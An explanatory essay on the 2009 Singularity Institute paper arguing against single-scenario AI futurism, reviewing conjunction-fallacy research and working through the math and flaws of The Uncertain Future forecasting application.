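# The Singularity Institute's 2009 Case Against Storytelling in AI Futurism

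## What did the 2009 paper propose, and what was it answering?

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009) is a short conference paper about how to forecast the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence. Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov and Rolf Nelson wrote it. All were from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit concerned with machines that would outthink people. They object to futurists' common habit of presenting one detailed course of events as the future. They would rather have people state a belief about each cause of AI progress, attach an uncertainty to each belief, and let a computer work out what the beliefs jointly imply. The paper introduces The Uncertain Future, a web application that does this and produces a set of probabilities for the date at which human-level AI arrives.

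The application's builders use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that can solve problems, take initiative and reach real-world goals about as competently as a person. The definition in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not require such a machine to be conscious, have a sense of humour or match people in every domain. The paper also uses the older term "strong AI".

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 because Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). The new name matters slightly for anyone quoting the paper, because the version now in circulation was reissued under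 it and so dates from 2013 or later. The authors presented the original at the 7th European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Bellaterra, Spain, on 2–4 July 2009. The reissue lists Rayhawk, Salamon and Anissimov under the institute and McCabe and Nelson as visiting fellows. It carries the note "This version contains minor changes" but does not specify them.

Work on the application began before the paper, in early 2008, with money from the institute, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). Most of the development took place that summer. The credits in the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a description that accompanies the source code, list Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume alongside the paper's five authors. Work continued through the following summer. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks with the institute in 2009 mentions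 continuing the project in a comment under Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). The website appeared around October 2009. The institute announced a beta version on 12 December, five months after the conference, and released the code under a free-software licence in February 2011. The application ran as a Java applet, a small program inside a web page, which shortened its life. By 2013 a commenter in LessWrong's thread on *The Uncertain Future* was calling Java in the browser "effectively dead" and asking for a version in another form.

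### AI futurism before 2009

The best-known AI forecasts of the time came from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that a judge could not tell from a human's. He expected the Singularity, a disruptive leap in human capability, around 2045. The book's headings include "Setting a Date for the Singularity", "The 2010 Scenario" and "The 2030 Scenario".

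The 2045 date rests on a chain of arithmetic, which AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed from the book:

- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world by then spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so each year's new hardware adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
- Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also about 10²⁶.
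- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware outdoes all human brains a billion times over. Kurzweil puts the Singularity there.

AI Impacts found it unclear why the break should come at a billionfold excess rather than at parity, a decade or so earlier. The date is less sensitive to errors about the brain than it looks. If the computing that a thousand dollars buys grows a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only a year or two. The date depends almost entirely on the trend continuing and on software keeping pace, and the calculation includes no estimate of the chance that either fails.

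Kurzweil expected the trend to continue because of the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential curves. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) said that war, peace, prosperity and recession do not disturb these curves. The Uncertain Future, by contrast, has its users estimate how likely nuclear war and other disasters are to interrupt research.

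Rayhawk and colleagues make a narrow complaint about Kurzweil. They grant that the 2005 book gives ranges for its predictions, including the ones about AI, but object that it doesn't give a probability for each range. Kurzweil's own scorecard, published the year after the paper, shows why that matters. Of 147 predictions for 2009 in an earlier book, Kurzweil counted 115, or 78%, as entirely correct. He judged them generously, counting music players clipped to a blouse towards computers "embedded in clothing and jewelry". Even if the count is right, the same result would make a forecaster who had been 80% sure of each prediction look very well calibrated and one who had been 99% sure look badly overconfident. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell which of the two Kurzweil was. His bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 shows which side he favoured, but gives little indication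 of how confident he was.

Kurzweil's framework had also reached philosophers. The same conference in Bellaterra had a track on the technological singularity. In its *Call for Papers* for the track, ECAP began with accelerating progress and the law of accelerating returns, then invited work on topics including the reliability of technological forecasts. This topic is very close to the paper's subject, although the paper does not include a note of its track.

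Other work was more careful but dealt with one factor at a time. Rayhawk and colleagues cite forecasts of the cost of computing power, the progress of chess programs (Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a machine would beat the world champion by 1998) and the economic effects of robots that replace human labour. Other writers, including Yudkowsky, had assumed that strong AI exists and asked who would then hold power. None of this work showed how a slowdown in chip-making, a war and a breakthrough in brain scanning might together affect when strong AI arrives. Rayhawk and colleagues say they found "few to no efforts" to treat the whole problem with the best formal tools.

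They also observe that published AI futurism is full of confident forecasts that contradict one another. They give no count, but *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) later provided one. It used a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled, and reduced each of 95 predictions of AI's arrival to a single median date. The experts' dates differed greatly from one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The study also found some support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The institute was not neutral, since it had by then spent several years arguing that such forecasts were unreliable, but the disagreement among the dates does not depend on who collected them.

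### Why the gap mattered for policy

The policy argument has two premises, both of which Rayhawk and colleagues credit to earlier writers. One is that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century. The other is that its effect would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution, human language or even the appearance of sexual recombination in evolution. They ask the reader only to give a non-negligible probability to both being true. Someone who puts the first at 20%, and the second at 50% if the first holds, gets a 10% chance of an upheaval on that scale within the century, which is more than enough to justify some effort to work out how present policy bears on it.

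The authors also warn that single forecasts lead policymakers to focus on the one or two futures that somebody has described. Policymakers then fail to plan for the wide range of other futures, which the authors call "everything else".

This is a good argument for caring about the forecast, but a weaker one for using formal modelling to produce it, since even the best available tools may fail to answer an important question. The paper also doesn't name any policy that a better probability distribution over dates would change.

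### The proposal

Rayhawk and colleagues propose software that breaks the question of when human-level AI will arrive into components that people can think about one at a time, such as how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) will last, how much computation a model of the brain needs, and how likely a nuclear war is. Users draw a probability distribution for each component, so even those who favour one answer must state how confident they are. Experts' published views appear beside each question for users who would rather defer to them. The software then combines the answers using a continuous-time Bayes net, a model of variables that change over time, each at a rate that depends on the state of certain others. It can produce forecasts from experts' estimates. It is also meant to educate users who enter their own estimates, by showing them what their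 beliefs imply and by helping two people who disagree about AI find the component on which they differ.

The application's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, groups the questions into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if research went on as usual, how a catastrophe would change the date, and how a method of boosting human intelligence would change it. One route to AI in the model is neuromorphic AI, which here means copying the brain in software closely enough to reproduce its general intelligence without fully understanding how it works. The questionnaire does not represent policy choices. The authors leave those to a later, more general system with "decision nodes" and describe the existing one as an early trial with many simplifications.

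They claim less novelty for the method than the title might suggest. They write that entering beliefs as probabilities is standard practice in many areas of forecasting, and they compare their approach to Trend Impact Analysis, in which a forecaster extends a historical trend as if nothing surprising will happen and then adjusts it for events that might disturb it. But they thought a combined model of this kind for AI was new.

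### The terms in the title

The paper's subtitle is *From Storytelling to Heavy-Tailed, High-Dimensional Probability Distributions*. The words "storytelling", "heavy-tailed" and "high-dimensional" appear only in the title. The text instead uses the plainer terms "storylines", variables with "a wide range of values", and "many variables". The paper doesn't define the three title words or build a separate argument on them.

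The application's front page includes the sentence "Most futurism is about telling a single, specific story about what might happen." A story in this sense is a scenario, a described course of future events, whose teller doesn't say how probable it is. The *mainline* is the course of events that a forecaster thinks most likely.

A **probability distribution** spreads 100% over all the values an uncertain quantity could take. For example, a forecaster in 2009 might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% for 2030–2049, 25% for 2050–2069, 15% for some later date and 20% for never. The mainline is arrival between 2030 and 2049, but the forecaster still sees a 70% chance that something else will happen. The application's builders interpreted such numbers as betting odds, so a person who says 30% should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the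 event occurs.

A distribution has a **heavy tail** when it gives extreme values much more probability than a bell curve does. The application relies mostly on one such distribution, the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, equal steps away from the middle add or subtract the same amount. On a log-normal they multiply or divide by the same factor. Suppose that the best guess for the length of a research project is 10 years, and compare a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5 years with a log-normal whose standard deviation is a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2). The two agree about the chance of overrunning 20 years and then part company:

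| Project takes more than | Bell curve | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 30 years | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 40 years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 32,000 |

The bell curve also gives a 1 in 44 chance that the project takes a negative amount of time, which a log-normal rules out. The application's *Frequently Asked Questions* give another reason for choosing the log-normal. Adding many independent quantities tends to produce a bell curve, while multiplying them tends to produce a log-normal, so the log-normal suits a quantity that is the product of several uncertain factors and whose estimate may be wrong by powers of ten.

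**High-dimensional** means that many variables are uncertain at once. With five variables, each of which can turn out low, middling or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and with ten there are 59,049. If each variable independently has a 60% chance of turning out middling, the future in which all five do is still the most likely of the 243, but its probability is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten variables it is 0.6%. Rayhawk and colleagues report the same effect in the application, where many users' mainline has less than half of the total probability.

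Those products assume **independence**, meaning that learning the value of one variable would not change the forecaster's estimates of the others. If all five variables rose and fell together, the future in which all five are middling would keep its full 60% probability. Real cases lie between these extremes, and the builders of The Uncertain Future list independence among its main simplifications.

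Under the **conjunction rule**, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, whether or not they are independent. P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and since P(B given A) is at most 1, the product is at most P(A). If human-level AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance of being neuromorphic if it does, then neuromorphic AI by 2050 has a 20% chance. Each further detail, such as the country or the company, can lower that figure or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. People often judge the more detailed description to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The phrase appears in the paper only in its reference list, in the title of a 1983 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, although that article is the only psychological evidence the paper cites against the single storyline.

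## Why would a detailed story about AI's future mislead?

Rayhawk and colleagues set out their case against the single storyline in one paragraph. It has five steps:

1. The future of AI depends on many variables, several of which could take a wide range of values.
2. Covering the plausible outcomes therefore takes a great many scenarios.
3. The best-known futurists concentrate on one.
4. People, including experts, place too much confidence in specific scenarios that they can easily picture.
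5. Policymakers end up neglecting "everything else".

The authors argue against "qualitative scenario analysis by single experts", which is narrower than storytelling in general. They don't discuss scenarios written by teams, or sets of scenarios with a probability for each, and their own application generates "probability distributions over scenarios". They also criticise simple trend extrapolation, because a trend can break when conditions differ from those in which it arose.

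They argue that AI is a bad subject for both methods because it has no precedent, is hard to picture, and is far enough in the future that background variables have time to interact in unexpected ways. They add that the high stakes can emotionally bias individuals and whole communities, but offer no evidence for this.

### How quickly a storyline loses probability

A storyline made of likely steps can still be unlikely. If each step independently has a 70% chance of going as the author expects, instead of the 60% in the earlier example, a storyline that depends on five steps has about a 17% chance of coming true, and one that depends on ten has about a 3% chance.

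If each of ten variables either goes as expected or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible futures. Under the same assumptions as before, three of the ten variables will surprise the author on average, and a set of scenarios would have to include the 109 most likely futures to cover half of the probability.

| Uncertain variables | Possible futures | Chance that all go as expected | Scenarios needed to cover half the probability |
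|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 17% | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3% | 109 |

These numbers hold only if the steps are independent, but a good story is usually causal, with each step making the next more likely. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 60% chance. To refute a scenario, a critic therefore has to show that its steps are separately uncertain, not just count them. Some differences between futures also don't matter to a policymaker. If only two of the ten variables affect what a government should do, four scenarios cover every case it needs to plan for.

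Rayhawk and colleagues remark that many users' mainlines hold less than half of the probability, but they give no number of users, average or example to support this. The arithmetic makes the remark believable, though the application itself produces some of the effect by asking for beliefs about "relatively independent" components and then compounding them.

An improbable story misleads nobody if the person who publishes it gives it a 3% chance. So the argument also needs evidence that people believe such stories more than they should.

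### The evidence from Tversky and Kahneman

The paper relies on Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) for that evidence. Its best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging probability by resemblance. Adding feminism makes the statement fit Linda better, though it cannot make it more probable.

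In a scenario about the future, the added detail is often a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of adding a cause with 245 students in April 1982 and, that July, with 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the Istanbul participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some participants estimated the probability that an event would happen in 1983, and others estimated the probability of the same event together with a cause. They chose from nine values, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The table shows the geometric means of their answers.

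| Who answered | Event | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

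All three differences were statistically significant. The forecasters rated a diplomatic break that came with an invasion of Poland more than three times as probable as a diplomatic break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman don't report how many people answered each version. Since nobody answered both, no forecaster made contradictory estimates.

This supports part of Rayhawk and colleagues' argument. Professionals gave higher estimates when the outcome came with a plausible cause than other professionals gave for the outcome alone. But this doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The 0.47% may have been too high, or the 0.14% may have been too low because those forecasters hadn't thought of Poland. The 2009 paper's claim of "excessive confidence" in the specific scenario holds only if the estimate for the scenario is too high. The Istanbul estimates were also all below 1%, whereas futurists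 normally think their storylines are likely.

The Istanbul participants were experts in forecasting, and nothing in the article indicates that they specialised in Soviet affairs. A test on physicians is better evidence about people working in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the options included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone.

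### Objections to the experiments

An added detail may give people new information. A forecaster who reads about Poland learns of a way a diplomatic break could happen, and can reasonably raise an estimate as a result. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results fit this account. They described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students. Half of the students who saw the statement "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it as more likely than drug addiction, but only 23% did when the statement left out the motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive had this effect when it was plausible but didn't come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the oil question produced a smaller effect than the Polish one because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of prices.

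When forecasters learn of a new way an outcome could happen, they should raise their estimate for the outcome itself to at least their estimate for it happening that way. People often fail to do this even when they compare the two directly. In a study of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The researchers then changed the longer statement so that a different, unrelated man was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%, which suggests that the link between age and heart attacks had caused many of the original errors.

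A different objection is that people misread the question. They may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and on that reading their answer breaks no law of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out:

- They changed the statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.
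- They asked most of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. Sixty of 62 said no.
- They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could never win unless the shorter one had come up too. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

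The wording of a question strongly affects how often people judge a combination more likely than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. The rate dropped to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Training also helps. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error in a version of the Linda problem that showed the two statements side by side.

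Questions about AI's future are awkward to ask in terms of frequencies, because there is only one future to count. But people can estimate the parts before they judge the whole, and The Uncertain Future makes them do so. The article that Rayhawk and colleagues cite for the problem therefore also gives some support to their solution. In it, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that decomposition and calculation give "some protection", but that judgments outside games of chance always keep an intuitive element.

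They also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how common the fallacy is in ordinary life. But the basic effect is reliable. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, a different group rated the probability of each statement in the Linda problem on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.38 for the feminist bank teller and 2.43 for the bank teller.

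### Does imagining more futures help?

An obvious remedy for a misleading storyline is to imagine several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about nearly twenty years of their forecasts. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, which was in question at the time because of Quebec's independence movement. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, then for each of many detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony.

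The basic probabilities had added up to 100%, as they should, but after the exercise they added up to an average of 158%. The error was worst among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities added up to 209%. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, were less affected. This reversed the book's main finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs.

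Rescaling inflated probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't fully correct them. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up. After picturing four routes to a break-up, the expert gives each of them 15%, for a total of 60%, and gives the various ways of staying together a total of 98%. The sum is 158%. Rescaling brings the chance of a break-up to 60/158, or 38%, which is still about 50% higher than the original estimate. Collins reports that the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs' after the foxes adjusted their figures in this way. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account of the book in *Mind Wide Open*, experts in a similar exercise on the Japanese economy raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst.

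In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found something similar when they had professional observers of world politics consider how history might have gone differently. Many of the observers surprised themselves, which is what advocates of scenarios hope for. But the more effort they spent exploring alternatives, the more likely they were to give too much probability to too many of those alternatives.

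These results strengthen one part of the 2009 argument. Rayhawk and colleagues had said that evaluating more scenarios wouldn't stop people from being overconfident in the ones they could picture. Tetlock's foxes considered alternatives but believed in too many of them at once. The Uncertain Future prevents one version of this mistake by calculating the probabilities of combined outcomes instead of asking users to guess them, so the total can't exceed 100%. But users can still enter inflated estimates, and a questionnaire that covers nuclear war, other disasters and the enhancement of human intelligence one after another may encourage them to.

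A later experiment found that training in scenarios made forecasters more accurate, though training in probability helped more. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to one of these courses, each about 45 minutes long, or to no training. The volunteers then answered forecasting questions about world events over several months. The differences were modest. Among people who worked alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

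The scenario course taught people to think of more possible futures, but it also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the Canadian result, where experts had to divide probabilities among many branches. The questions also stayed open for only about 100 days on average, so forecasters got quick feedback, which nobody forecasting AI decades ahead can get. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) later recommended combining the two methods by writing plausible scenarios and then judging how likely they are, which is close to what Rayhawk and colleagues wanted.

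### Vividness can push estimates either way

More recent experiments don't support a simple rule that people come to believe whatever they can picture. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test of climate messages with 1,654 participants, some of whom read personalised letters from the future that contrasted a world that had acted on climate change with one that hadn't. These readers felt more positive about the good future than the control group did, but thought it less likely. Their estimates of how likely the bad future was didn't change significantly. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive.

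*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different effect. Participants estimated which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, knowing how probable each kind of clue was if one suspect or the other was guilty. Some clues were equally probable in both cases, so they should not have changed the estimates. On average, people still revised their estimates after 76% of these clues, often to exactly 50%. The figure was 64% in a version that replaced the story with coloured balls and urns. When the researchers kept the story but replaced the useless clues with a plain statement that there was no new information, the jumps to 50% almost disappeared, so the irrelevant detail had made people forget what they had learned. If forecasters react in the same way, padding a scenario with detail would raise their estimates of unlikely events and lower their estimates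 of likely ones.

A survey on AI itself suggests the effect depends on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. There was no control group, and the audience heard arguments as well as a story, so some newcomers may have had good reason to change their minds.

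The Uncertain Future's own help text uses the conjunction fallacy to argue for higher estimates. Beside the question about disasters other than nuclear war, it suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they usually hear about it in general terms. It gives the example of a nuclear war between the US and China over Taiwan, which may seem more probable than nuclear war for any reason. The text credits the point to a chapter by Yudkowsky. This is consistent with the 2009 paper, because the fallacy is a mismatch between two estimates and either can be wrong. If someone gives human-level AI by 2050 a 5% chance, and human-level AI by 2050 through brain emulation a 10% chance, at least one number must change, but the conjunction rule doesn't determine which. The fallacy alone is therefore no reason to expect AI later or sooner than a vivid story suggests.

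The claim about policy is uncertain in the same way. Rayhawk and colleagues give no example of policymakers who neglected "everything else", but Tversky and Kahneman offer a reason to expect it. Scenarios make an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps, as a plan's success does, than when it can come about in many unlikely ways, as a careful plan's failure can. Suppose ten independent events could each disrupt AI research, and each has a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one disruption is about 40%, and a policymaker who dismisses the events one by one will overlook that risk. But a policymaker who reads a vivid account of each event, and comes to give each a 15% chance, will put the chance of at least one disruption at about 80%.

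## How does The Uncertain Future turn beliefs into probabilities?

The Uncertain Future calculates the chance that human-level AI will exist by each year from 2010 to 2070. It multiplies probabilities when several conditions must all hold. It adds probabilities and subtracts the overlap when any one of several events would be enough. An example for 2033, with invented inputs, shows how the steps fit together.

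### Copying the brain

According to *A5 Math*, one of the application's help pages, neuromorphic AI exists in a given year if AI is possible in principle, the best-funded project has enough hardware, and researchers know enough about the brain:

P(neuromorphic AI) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough brain knowledge)

The user enters the first probability directly, and it stays the same in every year. For the third, the user draws a log-normal distribution over the date at which brain science will have advanced far enough. The hardware condition combines three further beliefs. It holds when

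computing power per dollar × project budget > computing power needed

Dividing the required computing power by the budget gives a threshold, the amount of computing that each dollar has to buy. Both quantities are log-normal, so the threshold is too. On a log scale, the threshold's mean is the difference between the two quantities' means, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

Suppose a user's best guess is that a working model of the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and that the budget will be $10⁸ ($100 million), with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The threshold is then 10⁹ operations per second per dollar, with a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58 powers of ten. If a dollar buys 10^9.4 operations per second in 2033, hardware is a quarter of a standard deviation above the best-guess threshold, and the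 chance that it is sufficient is 60%. The real application also treats computing power per dollar as uncertain. In the model, it grows exponentially and then levels off towards a ceiling, which depends on when the user expects Moore's law to end.

If the user also gives AI a 90% chance of being possible and brain science a 40% chance of being ready by 2033, the chance of neuromorphic AI by then is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%.

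The hardware figure depends heavily on how much computing the brain needs, and the application's expert presets differ widely on this. A preset is a distribution that the user can load with one click and that the builders derived from a published statement. The "Kurzweil" preset puts the requirement at 10^14.5 operations per second and the "Bostrom" preset at 10^19.3, about 60,000 times as much. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, that difference corresponds to 24 years of hardware progress. In the example, the Kurzweil preset raises the chance of sufficient hardware to more than 99% and the Bostrom preset lowers it to 27%.

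### Every other kind of AI

For AI that doesn't copy the brain, the user draws a single distribution over dates. It is log-normal in the number of years since 1950, which the builders chose as the approximate start of serious AI work. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but the presets only make sense in base 10. A mean of 2.0 then puts the median date 10², or 100, years after 1950, in 2050, whereas natural logarithms would put it in 1957.

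| Preset | Mean | Standard deviation | Median date | Chance by 2033 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1.845 | 0.05 | 2020 | 93% | over 99% |
| Hawkins | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2050 | 21% | 79% |
| Bostrom | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2050 | 34% | 65% |
| Hofstadter | 2.17 | 0.1 | 2098 | under 1% | 18% |
| McCarthy | 2.30 | 0.2 | 2150 | 3% | 13% |

The application labels these presets as its builders' interpretations, and some are loose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50%. The preset puts it at 34%, but any other figure below 50% would also fit his remark. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only that the supercomputers of 2008 were powerful enough to match a brain, not when anyone would know how to program them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2002 that human-level AI might take five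 years or 500. The McCarthy preset gives the five-year outcome a 0.3% chance. Another preset, based on Moravec's prediction of fully intelligent robots before 2050, is mistakenly labeled with McCarthy's name.

The builders combine the two routes to AI with this formula:

P(AI) = P(neuromorphic) + P(non-neuromorphic) − P(neuromorphic) × P(non-neuromorphic)

The last term removes the cases where both kinds of AI exist, which the sum would otherwise count twice. With 22% for the neuromorphic route and the Bostrom preset's 34% for the other route, the chance of human-level AI by 2033 is 0.22 + 0.34 − 0.07, or about 48%.

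One flaw in the formula is that a log-normal distribution starting in 1950 gives some probability to dates that had already passed when the application appeared. The Bostrom preset gives a 13% chance that human-level AI arrived before 2010. The help pages describe no correction for this. Ruling out those years and rescaling the rest lowers the preset's chance of AI by 2033 from 34% to 24%, and the combined figure from 48% to about 40%.

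The other flaw is that the first question, whether AI is possible in principle, affects only the neuromorphic route. The FAQ for The Uncertain Future tells users who think human-level AI may be impossible to say so there. But by the documented formula, someone who answered 0% and then loaded the Bostrom preset would still get a 34% chance of AI by 2033.

### Faster research and disasters

The figures so far assume that research continues at its normal pace. The next step allows for people becoming better at research through drugs, devices, or the genetic selection of embryos over several generations. *A9 Math* measures the result in "research years". If AI would have arrived in 2060 at the normal pace, but enhanced scientists make ten extra years of progress by 2050, AI arrives in 2050.

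The model starts with 100,000 researchers. If 5,000 embryo-selected scientists join them, each doing the work of four ordinary ones, they add the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. If other technologies also make everyone 25% more productive, the total is 1.25 × (100,000 + 20,000), or the equivalent of 150,000 researchers, who complete 1.5 research years in each calendar year. Embryo-selected people count only from the age of 20, so a child conceived in 2020 makes no difference before 2040.

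The conversion treats research as perfectly divisible. It assumes that a million people working for one year achieve as much as a thousand people working for a thousand years, even though some experiments can't start until others finish. It also moves the whole AI curve forward, including the part that depends on chips and budgets, as if smarter scientists also made larger budgets and cheaper computers arrive sooner.

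For disasters, the user gives a yearly rate for nuclear war and another for everything else, with a range of uncertainty for each. If the two rates are 0.3% and 0.2%, the chance of at least one disaster between 2010 and 2033 is 1 − e^(−0.005 × 23), or about 11%. *A8 Math* adds a "disaster-proneness" that the model draws once and keeps for the whole period, so a world that is unusually dangerous in 2010 is still unusually dangerous in 2070. Over long periods, this makes at least one disaster less likely than it would be with a known rate of the same average. A rate known to be 1% a year gives a 45% chance of disaster over 60 years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance falls to 37%, because dangerous worlds often have several disasters and the model counts only whether there was at least one.

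According to *A10 Math*, the last graph shows the chance that either AI or a disaster has ended business as usual. In the example, this is 0.48 + 0.11 − 0.05, or 54%. If a user raises the chance of disaster to 30%, the curve rises to 64%, even though a disaster would delay AI. This makes the graph easy to misread as a forecast for AI alone. The earlier graph, which leaves disasters out, gives that forecast.

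### When beliefs move together

All these steps assume that the user's answers are independent of each other, which the builders admit in the FAQ is false. In their example, a discovery that a brain emulation must copy individual neurons to work would raise the estimates of both the hardware and the scientific knowledge required. A user may also be too optimistic about technology in general, which would skew many of the answers in the same direction.

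Correlation can have a large effect even when the user enters the same four numbers. In the running example, perfect correlation between hardware and brain knowledge raises the chance of neuromorphic AI from 22% to 36%, because the chance of meeting both requirements then equals the chance of meeting the less likely one. The combined chance of AI by 2033 rises from 48% to 58%. But if the two routes to AI are also perfectly correlated, the other route adds nothing to the neuromorphic one, and the combined chance falls to 36%.

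The builders say that assuming independence puts too little probability on very early and very late dates. They are right about late dates. If each of two routes has a 35% chance of still being unfinished in 2070, the chance that both are unfinished is 12% if they are independent and 35% if they are perfectly correlated. For early dates, correlation makes success more likely when several requirements must all be met, but less likely when either of two routes would be enough. The thin late tail is the bigger problem for a paper with "heavy-tailed" in its title, because it comes from the way the application combines its answers and remains even when every answer has a heavy tail.

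The model correlates each variable only with itself over time, and that correlation is perfect. If embryo selection is one standard deviation more effective than the user expected in one year, it is one standard deviation more effective in every year. The model assumes zero correlation between different variables, and users can't enter another value in the questionnaire.

### The fixed structure

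The FAQ's advice for overconfidence is to "just widen your distributions." This helps when a user has the right model and is too confident in a number, but not when the model leaves something out.

For example, the user can be as uncertain as they like about the size of the project budget, but it keeps one value from 2010 to 2070. In the running example, a budget of $100 million gave a 60% chance of enough hardware. If budgets instead grow a hundredfold by 2033, the threshold falls by two powers of ten and the chance rises to about 94%. A user who keeps the old best guess but widens its standard deviation from half a power of ten to two powers gets 56%, which is closer to 50% and further from the correct 94%. The user could enter the larger budget from the start, but then the model would overestimate the chance of enough hardware in the early years.

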